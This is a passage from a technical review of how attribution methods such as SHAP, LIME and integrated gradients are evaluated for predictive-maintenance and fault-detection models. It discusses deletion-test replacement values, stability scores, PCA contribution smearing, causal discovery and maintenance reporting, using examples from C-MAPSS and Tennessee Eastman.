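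Standardising the data makes zero equal to the average, which removes this disagreement but not the problem of correlation. For the two identical thermometers, with the model $10x_1-9x_2$ and both readings at 2, setting thermometer 1 to its average of zero changes the output from 2 to −18, so it appears extremely important in this test. Setting it to 2, the value implied by its twin, changes nothing. The test with zeros matches marginal SHAP's attributions of 20 and −18, but this doesn't confirm them, because both calculations rely on thermometers that disagree.

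A deletion test is exactly circular for occlusion if it removes the same parts and uses the same replacement value. Occlusion ranks parts by how much the output changes when each is removed, and the test's first step measures that same change, so no other method can do better on that step.

### How much the replacement value matters

In their C-MAPSS experiments, Nguyen and colleagues used zeros as the reference for integrated gradients and as the replacement value in both occlusion and the deletion test. On 40 engines from FD001, removing the highest-ranked 20% of readings changed the predicted life by 35.8 cycles for integrated gradients and 35.3 for occlusion. The change was only 12.6 cycles for attention weights, but that test used a transformer while the others used an LSTM, so the difference in models may explain part of the gap. The study also did not compare these results with a random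 ranking.

On the subsets with six operating conditions, occlusion did better than integrated gradients, scoring 60.8 cycles to 41.5 on FD002 and 51.6 to 35.1 on FD004. Occlusion and the test both replace values with zero, which here is the average over all six conditions and can be unrealistic for a single one. Occlusion's lead could come from this shared replacement. Each result also comes from one network and 20 engines.

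The weak result for attention matters because papers still present attention heatmaps as diagnoses. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) calls its heatmaps for FD001 engines "directly actionable by maintenance engineers". The model's attention weights apply to time steps, so they cannot show which sensor to inspect. Nguyen and colleagues tested a different network, so their result does not refute the claim. Engineers should still ask for a deletion test before they act on such a heatmap.

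An earlier comparison shows the influence of replacement values more directly. Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, explained a convolutional network trained on N-CMAPSS, NASA's newer engine data with complete flights. They used 256 windows of 20 channels and 160 time steps, divided each series into segments, and let LIME and SHAP mask the segments in five ways. These are the selectivity scores, where higher is better:

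| What LIME or SHAP put in a masked segment | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.835 | 0.800 |
| One | 0.728 | 0.692 |
| The segment's own mean | 0.573 | 0.582 |
| Normal noise | 0.582 | 0.581 |
| Uniform noise | 0.560 | 0.581 |

LIME's and SHAP's scores differ by at most 0.036 when both methods use the same replacement. Changing the replacement moves LIME's score by up to 0.275 and SHAP's by up to 0.219, so an engineer choosing between the two methods would do better to consider the replacement first.

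The high scores for zeros are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which replacement it used for each row of the selectivity test, though it gives zero as an example. If it always used zeros, the versions that mask with zeros had an advantage. If it matched the replacement to the explainer, the rows come from different tests. Masking with the segment's own mean has a different weakness. A slowly changing sensor stays close to its mean over a short segment, so masking it barely changes the input and gives LIME almost no information.

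### When the replacement looks like a class

A replacement value can also resemble one of the conditions a classifier has learned. Suppose a classifier associates low vibration with a healthy bearing. Zeroing the highlighted readings of a faulty bearing soon changes the prediction to "healthy", but zeroing those of a healthy bearing leaves the prediction unchanged, even if the explanation is correct. The same explainer then seems good for faults and useless for normal operation.

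Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found such differences between classes on four public data sets, including engine noise and wafer production. They tested two networks, five explanation methods and six ways of replacing readings. The best replacement differed between networks on the same data, and the replacements with the highest average scores often had the largest gaps between classes. They also cite an earlier benchmark of 16 replacements in which, for most data sets, no replacement changed more than 60% of the predicted classes.

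In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested deletion scores on synthetic 150-step series with a distinguishing pattern in a known place. Across eight data sets, the scores correlated only weakly with how well the attributions located the pattern. Which class had the better explanations often depended on which of the two measures was used.

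This means that a good deletion score is not evidence that an explanation has found the physical event. The scores may still be correct, because if a network recognises a 60-step wave from ten of its steps, a faithful explanation highlights those ten and misses the other 50. Neither experiment included LIME or Kernel SHAP, although researchers often apply these tests to both. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that such tests have severe limitations as measures of faithfulness.

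### Stability, consistency and other indirect scores

Several common scores need no deletion at all. Consistency compares two explanations of the same observation, with attributions $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$:

$$C=\frac{1}{1+\lVert\Phi_1-\Phi_2\rVert}$$

For the toy model of bearing temperature and vibration, SHAP gave attributions of 4 and 1, and the on/off form of LIME gave 4.25 and 1.25. The distance between the two pairs is 0.35, so the consistency is 0.74. If the monitor reported its score in units a tenth as large, every attribution would be ten times larger and the consistency would fall to 0.22.

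In *Performance of Explainable AI Methods in Asset Failure Prediction*, Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues (2022) rescaled attributions before comparing explanations on FD003. Their five models had similar errors, from 14.8 to 15.4 cycles. Explanations were most consistent between similar models explained with the same method, such as two tree-based models explained with SHAP. They were less consistent when LIME and SHAP were applied to the same model.

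Another measure was stability, defined as the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the readings, among nearby observations. SHAP was more stable than LIME on ten test engines. It was also more stable than the explanations of an Explainable Boosting Machine, even though those explanations cannot misrepresent the model. An Explainable Boosting Machine adds up learned curves for the sensors, and engineers can read its explanation directly from those curves.

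LIME's quartile bins may explain part of its instability, because a sensor's coefficient can jump when its reading crosses the edge of a bin. Jakubowski and colleagues plotted an example in which LIME's attribution stayed flat early and late in the engine's life and fluctuated in between, which fits this explanation.

A poor model can also have stable explanations. In *Through the Lens of Explainability*, Benguessoum, Lourenço and colleagues used data from seven industrial furnaces to predict how many more runs a furnace would complete before failing. They explained three networks with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction backwards through a network and divides it among the inputs.

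| Network | Prediction error (RMSE) | Sensitivity of explanation | Sparseness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 36.59 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 4.85 |
| LSTM | 16.89 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 4.32 |
| LSTM with dual attention | 9.59 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 4.50 |

They conclude that engineers must trade accuracy against explainability, because the CNN, the least accurate network, has more robust and simpler explanations. Its explanations did change less when the inputs changed slightly, but stability alone is not a sign of quality, so this is no clear advantage. The CNN's explanations were also the least simple by both measures. They had the lowest sparseness, meaning that credit was least concentrated on a few inputs, and the highest complexity, meaning that credit was most evenly spread.

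In a study of hard drives, the conclusion and the figures also diverge. Amato, Ferraro and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Assessment of eXplainable AI Tools*, summarise an earlier comparison that used an LSTM to sort drives into four health levels. They report that SHAP outperforms LIME across various metrics. On the three quantitative tests, the score is one win each and a tie:

- Identity, whether the same input always gets the same explanation: 100% for SHAP and 0% for LIME.
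- Stability, whether similar inputs get similar explanations: 95.5% for LIME and 85.5% for SHAP.
- Separability, whether different inputs get different explanations: 100% for both.

LIME fails the identity test only because it samples randomly, and a fixed seed would raise its score to 100%. Separability is no better a test of quality, since two windows that differ only in a sensor the model ignores could reasonably have the same explanation.

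*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) measures SHAP's fidelity by whether the attributions add up to the model's output. Exact Shapley values always do, because of the efficiency axiom. For the identical thermometers, both $(20,-18)$ and $(1,1)$ add up to the output of 2, so both would receive a perfect score. The measure can detect sampling error in Kernel SHAP, but not unrealistic replacements.

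### Agreement with a simpler model or an engineer

In *Machine Learning Interpretability Techniques for Outage Prediction* (2020), Jalali, Schindler and colleagues explained a support vector model and two recurrent networks, using data from 13 sensors on simulated engines. They compared the explanations with the coefficients of a linear regression and the feature importances of a small decision tree. They judged LIME the most suitable method, partly because its results resembled those of the two simple models.

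This is weak evidence that LIME was faithful. LIME fits a linear model itself, and a recurrent network may use different sensors from a linear regression trained on the same data. The match could also easily have happened by chance, because the simple models pointed to nine of the 13 sensors, and three sensors drawn at random would all be among those nine 29% of the time.

SHAP was rated lower mainly because of software limitations. Jalali and colleagues could not run it on the recurrent networks because the versions available in 2020 did not support the networks' input or the version of TensorFlow they used. Their partial dependence and ALE plots covered only models that received the mean of each window. The study is better evidence for choosing a linear model. With remaining life capped at 120 cycles, linear regression had an error of 13.6 cycles, compared with 14.1 and 15.2 for the two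 recurrent networks. An engineer with those results could have used the linear regression and read its coefficients.

Engineers can also check explanations against what they know about the process. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* compares SHAP and integrated gradients on a fault classifier for the Tennessee Eastman plant. The two methods agreed on most faults, and their results were often sensible. For example, when the feed of one reactant failed, both highlighted the valve that controls that feed.

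SHAP and integrated gradients differed for a random disturbance in feed composition. SHAP ranked compressor work and the separator's cooling-water temperature highest, while integrated gradients ranked the reactor's cooling-water temperature and flow highest. The researchers considered SHAP more informative because its variables had deviated further from normal. However, the size of a deviation does not reliably indicate its source in a controlled plant, and the classifier could have used either pair. SHAP also gave the stripper's temperature a score of −3.19, the second largest in magnitude after 5.04 for compressor work, but the researchers left this negative score out of their comparison.

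Checking explanations for plausibility helps find absurd ones. It cannot confirm that an explanation is correct, because an engineer may find a list of important sensors convincing even if the model used none of them.

### Smoothing, window length and the cap on remaining life

Choices made before training also affect these scores. Ndao, Youness and colleagues, in *Enhancing Explainability in Predictive Maintenance* (2024), trained an LSTM on FD004 with 120 combinations of smoothing, window length and the cap on remaining life. They explained each model with LIME, Kernel SHAP and L2X, which trains a second network to pick the most informative inputs.

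Smoothing makes each value depend on earlier readings. The formula adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the new reading to $1-\alpha$ of the previous smoothed value. With $\alpha=0.5$, a sudden rise of 10 appears as 5 in the first smoothed value. With $\alpha=0.1$, it appears as 1 and takes seven cycles to pass 5, so an explanation may highlight a time step several cycles after the event. Zeroing one smoothed value also creates a sudden drop that smoothing would have prevented.

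With 14 sensors, extending the window from 20 to 60 cycles increases the number of inputs from 280 to 840, so attributions estimated from the same number of samples are less precise. If remaining life is capped at 100 cycles, the model learns to output 100 for an engine with 140 cycles left, so there is no prediction of 140 to explain. Prediction errors are also not comparable across caps, since an output of 100 for that engine is correct under a cap of 100 but 40 cycles too low under a cap of 140 or more.

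Ndao and colleagues found that some scores hardly changed with the smoothing or the cap, and that Kernel SHAP's scores varied most. They chose $\alpha=0.5$, a 40-cycle window and a cap of 100 as the best settings. With these settings, Kernel SHAP had slightly better selectivity than LIME, at 0.68 against 0.65. For one engine, LIME and Kernel SHAP each identified four important sensors, with only one in common.

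Several of their six scores also overlap. Coherence measures how much the prediction error changes when unimportant readings are removed, and completeness divides the new error by the original one. Coherence and completeness were 0.17 and 0.83 for both LIME and Kernel SHAP, and 0.41 and 0.58 for L2X. Each pair adds up to about 1, so the two scores probably contain the same information, and counting both gives it double weight. Stability was 1.00 for all three methods, so it did not help to choose between them.

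### Why the rankings disagree

| Study | Data | Preferred method | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalali and colleagues | C-MAPSS | LIME | Resembled simple models and ran on recurrent networks |
| Jakubowski and colleagues | C-MAPSS | SHAP | More stable |
| Solís-Martín and colleagues | N-CMAPSS | Grad-CAM | Highest on five of eight scores |
| Amato and colleagues | Hard drives | SHAP | Same explanation every time |
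| Ndao and colleagues | C-MAPSS | Kernel SHAP | Better selectivity and less dependence on position |
| Nguyen and colleagues | C-MAPSS | Occlusion or integrated gradients | Larger effect when deleted |

These studies do not establish a general ranking. Even on stability alone, Jakubowski and colleagues found SHAP more stable than LIME, Amato and colleagues found the opposite, and Ndao and colleagues found no difference. In the N-CMAPSS study, LIME was more stable than SHAP with all five replacements. The disagreement is not surprising, because the studies used different formulas for stability, different versions of SHAP and different players.

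Researchers interpret some scores in opposite ways. Solís-Martín and colleagues treat high coherence and high congruency (the standard deviation of coherence) as good, while Ndao and colleagues treat low values of both as good. Grad-CAM, a method that uses the gradients and activations inside a convolutional network, had the highest value of the 13 variants on both scores, so it would rank last instead of first under Ndao and colleagues' interpretation.

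Two of Grad-CAM's other three wins were ties at the maximum of 1.000, for identity and separability. Its clear advantage was in stability, where it scored 0.653 compared with 0.554 for the best version of LIME. But Grad-CAM had more chances to score well, because the researchers tried 121 combinations of two settings (each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1) and compared the network's layers before reporting the best result.

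### Making the tests harder to fool

**Comparing two orders of deletion** helps to separate the explanation from the general damage done by replacing readings. The degradation score removes the most relevant readings first in one run and the least relevant first in another:

$$DS=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(q_i^{\text{least first}}-q_i^{\text{most first}}\bigr)$$

Here $q_i$ is the prediction after $i$ replacements. If replacing any reading changes the prediction by the same amount, the score is zero. But the score still depends on the replacement values. For the bearing monitor, an explanation that ranks temperature first scores $[(8-6)+(0-0)]/2=1$ when zeros replace the readings and $[(9-13.5)+(8.5-8.5)]/2=-2.25$ when averages do.

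An average degradation score can hide a failure on one class. In their study of class-dependent effects, Baer and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty equal to half the difference between the two classes' scores. If an explainer scores 1 for faults and 0 for normal operation, the average and the penalty are both 0.5, so the adjusted score is zero. The penalty shows that a problem exists, but not whether the explainer or the replacement values caused it.

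Training the classifier on masked inputs makes the altered windows less unfamiliar to it. Baer and colleagues describe earlier work that does this. But the result applies to the newly trained classifier, and an engineer may need to explain one that is already running.

**More realistic replacements** address the cause more directly. In *DiffLIME*, Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2025) replaced LIME's random changes with signals from a diffusion model, a neural network that generates examples by gradually removing noise. They trained the model to reproduce features of vibration signals, such as their main frequencies and their envelope (the outline of their peaks), then explained fault classifiers on two bearing datasets.

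DiffLIME roughly halved LIME's instability, from 1.035 to 0.507 for one network and from 0.572 to 0.309 for another. Coherence improved only slightly, by 0.004 to 0.028. TS-MULE, the segment-based variant of LIME, had the best selectivity in three of the four comparisons. DiffLIME needed about 1,000 seconds of preparation, and each explanation then took about one second, compared with less than 0.2 seconds for LIME.

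The researchers also built a test with an intended answer by making an artificial target depend on which of ten envelope shapes a signal had. DiffLIME ranked the correct shape first in 40% of cases and in the top three in nearly 60%, compared with 10% and 30% for random guessing. Realistic signals therefore helped the method find useful information, but its first choice was still usually wrong.

A reasonable deletion test for a remaining-life model replaces whole sensor signals with stretches of data from similar engines in the same operating regime. It should use at least one replacement that the explainer did not use, and compare the results with those from random sensor rankings. Reporting each fault and regime separately prevents a good average from hiding a failure. If changing the replacement changes which of two explainers scores better, the test has not shown that either is better.

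Another option is to build a model whose intermediate results engineers can check. Henry and colleagues did this for N-CMAPSS with a tree of readable rules that estimates the health of each component, then its damage, and finally remaining life. They fitted the component estimates to physical targets and froze them before training the final stage, so that training for better life predictions could not change what the estimates meant. The model uses 13 sensor averages per flight and 411 rules, and its error was 8.44 cycles on engines with several faults and 11.51 across all fault types. An engineer can compare its estimate of compressor health with the simulator's true value, which is a more direct test than deleting readings. Such values are rarely available for real engines, so engineers would need to check the component estimates against inspections.

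## From a highlighted sensor to a maintenance decision

Even an attribution that accurately shows which inputs the model used can miss the part that broke. That part may have no sensor of its own, or the fault may have stronger effects elsewhere in the plant.

### A stuck valve with normal readings

Suppose a tank has a valve at its inlet and another at its outlet, a level sensor, and a flow meter on the outlet only. A controller holds the level steady by moving the outlet valve. After a period of high throughput, an operator sends a command to close the inlet valve from 60% to 50%, but it sticks at 60%. Water keeps flowing in at 24 litres a minute instead of dropping to 20, so the controller keeps the outlet valve further open than it would otherwise be. The historian stores the 50% command, not the inlet valve's true position.

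| Channel | Normal at this throughput (mean ± standard deviation) | Now | Standard deviations from normal | SHAP attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet valve command | 50 ± 2% | 50% | 0 | −1 |
| Tank level | 600 ± 5 mm | 605 mm | 1 | 0 |
| Outlet valve position | 50 ± 2% | 60% | 5 | 24 |
| Outflow (litres per minute) | 20 ± 1 | 24 | 4 | 15 |

If the detector adds up the squared deviations, the score is 42, compared with a background average of 4. Marginal SHAP gives each channel its squared deviation minus 1. The outlet valve therefore receives 24 of the 38 points above the average, and the broken inlet valve receives −1. These values explain the score correctly, but a technician who replaced the outlet valve would remove a working part and leave the fault in place.

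Mishra and colleagues call this the "symptom-as-cause" trap. Their remedy, conditional replacement, can help here only if the detector checks how the channels relate, because each inlet command reading looks normal by itself.

The Tennessee Eastman plant has the same problem. Several of its simulated faults affect the reactor directly, including a sticking cooling valve, a change in the temperature of the cooling water and a change in heat transfer. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* reports that the reactor temperature, the outlet temperature of its cooling water and the signal to its cooling valve dominate the explanations for these faults. These explanations are less specific than the classifier's labels. They narrow the search to the reactor's cooling, but a technician still has to find out whether the valve, the water supply or the heat exchanger is at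 fault.

LIME and Shapley values also fall short for detectors that compare a prediction with a reading. *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2021) points out that they explain the prediction, not how far the actual reading departs from it. Suppose a model predicts a building's energy use as $2x$, and $x$ is now 5. LIME's slope is 2 whether the meter reads the predicted 10 or an abnormal 14. The paper's method instead looks for a small change in the inputs that would bring the prediction closer to the meter reading. Ignoring the penalty on large changes, it would raise $x$ from 5 to 7. This explains the deviation, but only in terms of measured inputs. If the real cause were an open window that no sensor recorded, the method would still attribute the deviation to one of the sensors.

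### Contribution plots and smearing

Process engineers met this problem long before SHAP. Since the 1990s, many have monitored plants with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds a few directions in which normal readings vary together. The model splits the standardised readings $x$ into a part that follows these directions and a residual $\tilde x$:

$$\tilde x=(I-PP^{\mathsf T})\,x=\tilde C x,\qquad \text{SPE}=\sum_i \tilde x_i^2$$

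The columns of $P$ are the directions the model keeps. An alarm sounds when the squared prediction error (SPE) exceeds a limit, and a contribution plot then shows each sensor's share of the SPE, $\tilde x_i^2$.

Suppose three sensors normally vary along one direction, $(6,3,2)/7$. All three should read zero, but sensor 1 develops an error of 4.9:

| | Sensor 1 (faulty) | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
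| Reading | 4.9 | 0 | 0 |
| PCA estimate | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Residual | 1.3 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| Contribution | 1.69 | 3.24 | 1.44 |
| Reconstruction-based contribution | 6.37 | 3.97 | 1.57 |

The faulty reading raises its own estimate to 3.6, which hides most of the error. It also raises the estimates for the other two sensors, so their correct readings look wrong. Sensor 2 gets the largest contribution although it works correctly. Engineers call this smearing. A bigger fault would not make the plot clearer, because all three contributions grow in proportion.

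Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, proposed a different measure: how much the SPE falls when sensor $i$ takes whatever value makes the SPE smallest. This gives

$$\text{RBC}_i=\frac{\tilde x_i^2}{\tilde c_{ii}}$$

where $\tilde c_{ii}$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $\tilde C$. For sensor 1 this entry is 13/49, so the reconstruction-based contribution is 6.37, which is the entire SPE. Setting sensor 1 back to zero would remove the alarm completely.

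Alcala and Qin also proved that if one sensor's error is the only departure from the mean, no other sensor can score higher than the faulty one. For an error of size $f$ in sensor $j$, the faulty sensor scores $\tilde c_{jj}f^2$ and any other sensor $i$ scores $\tilde c_{ij}^2f^2/\tilde c_{ii}$. The other sensor's score can't exceed the faulty sensor's because $\tilde c_{ij}^2\le\tilde c_{ii}\tilde c_{jj}$ for every matrix of this type.

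They then simulated 2,000 single-sensor faults in a system with six sensors and normal noise. For the faults that the SPE detected, ordinary contributions identified the right sensor 78.3% of the time and reconstruction-based ones 90.9%. When they explained a combined index, which also covers unusually large movements along the normal directions, the figures rose to 95.3% and 97.9%. Switching from the SPE to the combined index therefore improved accuracy more than switching from ordinary to reconstruction-based contributions.

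The new measure reduces smearing without removing it, since sensors 2 and 3 still have sizeable values in the table. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, showed that the measure can also fail when two sensors are faulty at once. In their simulations of double faults, ordinary contributions to the SPE gave the correct answer at most 7% of the time. Ranking the sensors by their distance from the normal mean did better overall than all the contribution plots they tested. They recommend this simple ranking unless engineers can give the principal components a physical meaning.

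That advice suits broken sensors better than broken machinery, because the simulated faults changed only the sensor readings, with no reaction from the plant. In the tank example, the outlet valve is the channel furthest from its mean, so the simple ranking also puts the symptom first. Smearing can affect autoencoders as well as PCA. An autoencoder compresses its input and expands it again, so one faulty reading can distort its estimates of the others.

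### Learning causes from recorded data

Causal discovery algorithms try to recover a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. With such a graph, an engineer could trace a highlighted symptom back to its source. In *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025), dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling used SHAP to select ten of the 52 Tennessee Eastman variables, then applied five of these algorithms to the ten. Each rests on assumptions that a plant can violate:

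- The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes links between variables that turn out to be independent, if necessary after accounting for others. It assumes that the data include every common cause, and that independence in the data always reflects the causal structure.
- FCI and its faster version, RFCI, allow for unmeasured common causes.
- LiNGAM assumes linear effects and noise that does not follow a normal distribution.
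- NOTEARS searches for the graph by continuous optimisation, and like the others it assumes that no chain of causes leads back to its start.

A control loop leads back to its start because the level moves the valve and the valve changes the level. Giving each variable a separate copy for every time step turns the loop into a chain but makes the graph much larger.

The five graphs agreed that the cooling-water flows to the reactor and condenser were central, as SHAP had found. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because SHAP had chosen the ten variables, so a cause that it ranked low could not appear in any of the graphs. Dropping the other 42 variables also turns any common causes among them into unmeasured ones, which violates an assumption of the PC algorithm. Keeping all 52 avoids this, but dos Santos and colleagues show that the resulting graph is too tangled to read.

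Good control can also hide a cause from these algorithms. Suppose cold raw material enters a heated vessel, and the controller adds just enough heat to compensate. The material's temperature still affects the vessel, but the data may show no connection between that temperature and product quality. An algorithm that removes links between statistically independent variables would then miss a real cause. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) builds this effect into simulated batch plants, where tighter control moves more of a slow disturbance from the controlled variable to the actuator. Ziletti tested eight methods for finding the direct causes of an outcome such as quality or yield, and all of them performed worse as control loops, delays, hidden common causes and other difficulties were combined.

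Causal models can still add information that correlation lacks. Chen and Li (2026), in *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships*, give the example of fuel flow and exhaust temperature in a jet engine. More fuel makes the exhaust hotter, but a cooler exhaust does not make the control system reduce the fuel. On C-MAPSS, their model with directed links predicted remaining life more accurately than models based on correlation. However, knowing which measurement affects the other does not identify the worn part. A worn compressor can raise both fuel flow and exhaust temperature, but the wear itself is not one of the measurements.

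Engineers often don't need to learn the graph, because the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram already shows many of the links. In the tank example, the diagram shows that the level controller moves the outlet valve. An engineer can then ask what would make the controller open it. Excess inflow is an obvious answer, which leads to the inlet valve. This takes a few minutes, but the diagram can't show leaks or other unintended connections.

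### Equations, rules and readable models

A physical rule could have detected the stuck valve directly. The flow implied by the inlet command should equal the outflow plus the rate at which the tank fills. Here the command implies 20 litres a minute, the outflow meter reads 24 and the level is steady, so 4 litres a minute are unaccounted for. The main possible causes are a faulty inlet valve, a faulty outflow meter or an unmeasured source of water. This list gives maintenance staff a much better starting point than a high attribution for the outlet valve.

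Such rules take work to write and keep up to date, and they require process knowledge, although some software can derive rules from data. Fung and colleagues consider physical models best suited to systems that closely follow known laws, such as robots and power grids, and note that building them takes a strong understanding of the system. A plant can still benefit without a complete physical model by running a few mass and energy balances around its most important equipment alongside a neural network.

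Another option is a model that engineers can read without LIME or SHAP. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) distinguishes models whose rules or parameters have a clear meaning from methods that produce reasons for individual predictions afterwards. The turbofan model by Henry and colleagues, described earlier, is of the first kind. For example, an engineer can inspect and object to its rule that assigns a particular loss of compressor efficiency when one temperature is high, one pressure is low and another is medium.

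The model has 333 fitted parameters, compared with 10,631 for the smallest earlier model it was compared against. That earlier model had a lower error, 8.20 cycles against 11.51, but the inputs and the cap on remaining life differed, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by making the model readable.

The model also cannot diagnose every component. Henry and colleagues tried all 286 combinations of three sensors for each of ten health values, two per component. Six health values passed their tests, three only narrowly. No combination worked for the fan or the low-pressure compressor. When they withheld all engines with isolated fan faults from training, the error on those engines rose to 19.59 cycles, and the predictions were too optimistic.

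They describe this failure as legible because the damage score rises only part of the way as the engine approaches failure. But the shortfall is recognisable only when the engine's true remaining life is known. In service, a partial rise would look like mild wear. A maintenance manual for such a model should therefore list the components it can't assess, so that nobody takes a low damage score as evidence that the fan is healthy.

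### What practitioners have said about attributions

Fung and colleagues also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems how useful attributions would be. They showed them a sample output for an attack on SWaT, with between two and 34 channels listed in order of attribution. They also varied the error rate, meaning how often the list would leave out the manipulated channel. The participants rated each combination from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The table shows the average ratings, with the error rates in brackets:

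| Channels shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

Showing all 34 channels, which can't leave out the right one, scored only 2.43. Fung and colleagues conclude that operators would prefer to see 10 to 20 channels. But within each column, the longer lists usually also had lower error rates. When both lists had a 10% error rate, five channels scored 4.14 and 20 channels scored 3.14. The shorter list also scored higher at 30% and 40%, there was no difference at 20%, and the longer list scored slightly higher only at 5%. The participants may therefore have valued accuracy more than length. They may also have judged each list relative to others in the same column, which would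 exaggerate the gap at 10%.

With seven participants, one person changing one rating by one point moves the average by 0.14, which is the entire difference between 10 and 20 channels at 5%. The sample is too small to determine the best list length, but it does support the conclusion that these participants find little use in a list that often misses the source or one that includes every channel.

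Some participants complained of false alarms that led to "wild goose chases", and others of alerts with too little context to trace a cause. They said they would use attributions to choose diagnostic tests, consult written procedures or search the control system's logs. However, most worked in security or engineering, none gave maintenance as their role, and they rated hypothetical outputs without diagnosing a fault.

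Newer evidence is even more limited. Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, collected informal feedback from two process engineers and a specialist in rock-crushing rolls. A language model had turned SHAP values into written explanations of why an optimiser recommended new settings for the rolls. The three experts found the explanations helpful overall, but they skipped the detailed attributions and looked for the recommendation first. One, who had no background in SHAP, couldn't understand the section on SHAP values. The experts also preferred rounded numbers and percentages.

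Putting the recommendation first works well for an optimiser, which produces one. An anomaly detector only produces an alarm, so somebody has to add the recommendation. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) similarly argues that turning a SHAP plot into a decision to replace a cutting tool takes expertise that a workshop may not have. If a language model writes the summary, an engineer should check that "the detector relied on the outlet valve" has not become "the outlet valve is faulty".

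Kozielski (2023), in *Contextual Explanations for Decision Support in Predictive Maintenance*, argues that attributions usually don't help operators recognise false alarms and suggests showing earlier explanations beside the current one. Alarms with the same cause should have similar explanations, while unrelated outliers may each have a different one. Kozielski tested this on recordings from a coal crusher in a power station. More than two months before the first failure, vibration at one of the crusher's two sensors fell noticeably, which an operator watching only for rising vibration could miss. A history of attributions can reveal such a lasting change, but it can't distinguish a worn machine from a drifting sensor, because both can produce the same explanation week after week.

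The missing test is one in which maintenance staff diagnose real or simulated faults with and without attributions. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026), a review, says that the effect of faster explanation methods on operators' confidence still needs empirical validation. Confidence alone would be a poor measure, since a convincing explanation of the tank alarm could send a technician to the wrong valve more quickly. Time to the correct diagnosis and the number of working parts replaced would be more informative.

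### What an explanation report should contain

An explanation report should let another engineer repeat the calculation and let a technician test the conclusion. For the tank alarm, it could contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Player | One channel over the whole window, four players in total |
| Replacement rule | Marginal |
| Background set | 100 windows of steady operation at the same throughput |
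| Budget | All 16 coalitions, 1,600 model evaluations |
| Repeat agreement | Outlet valve first in ten of ten runs, and with five of five retrained models |
| Check on the machine | Compare the inlet valve's true position with its command of 50% |

The first five entries describe the calculation, and all of them could be correct even if the conclusion about the machine is wrong. Only the check can confirm or refute a diagnosis, so the engineer should write down in advance what each result would mean. If the inlet valve is at 60%, it is stuck. If it is at 50%, the engineer should test the outflow meter and look for another source of water. Quick checks that don't interrupt production should come first.

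Practitioners tend to skip the details, so the report should open with a sentence a technician can act on: "The outlet valve is open further than normal, possibly because of extra inflow; check the inlet valve's position before working on the outlet valve." The table can follow for anyone who needs to review the calculation.

The technician should then record what the inspection found, even if it found nothing. After a few dozen alarms, the plant has its own collection of cases with known causes. Engineers can use it to measure how often the highlighted channel led the technician to the fault, and to check whether SHAP does better than listing the channels with the largest errors.
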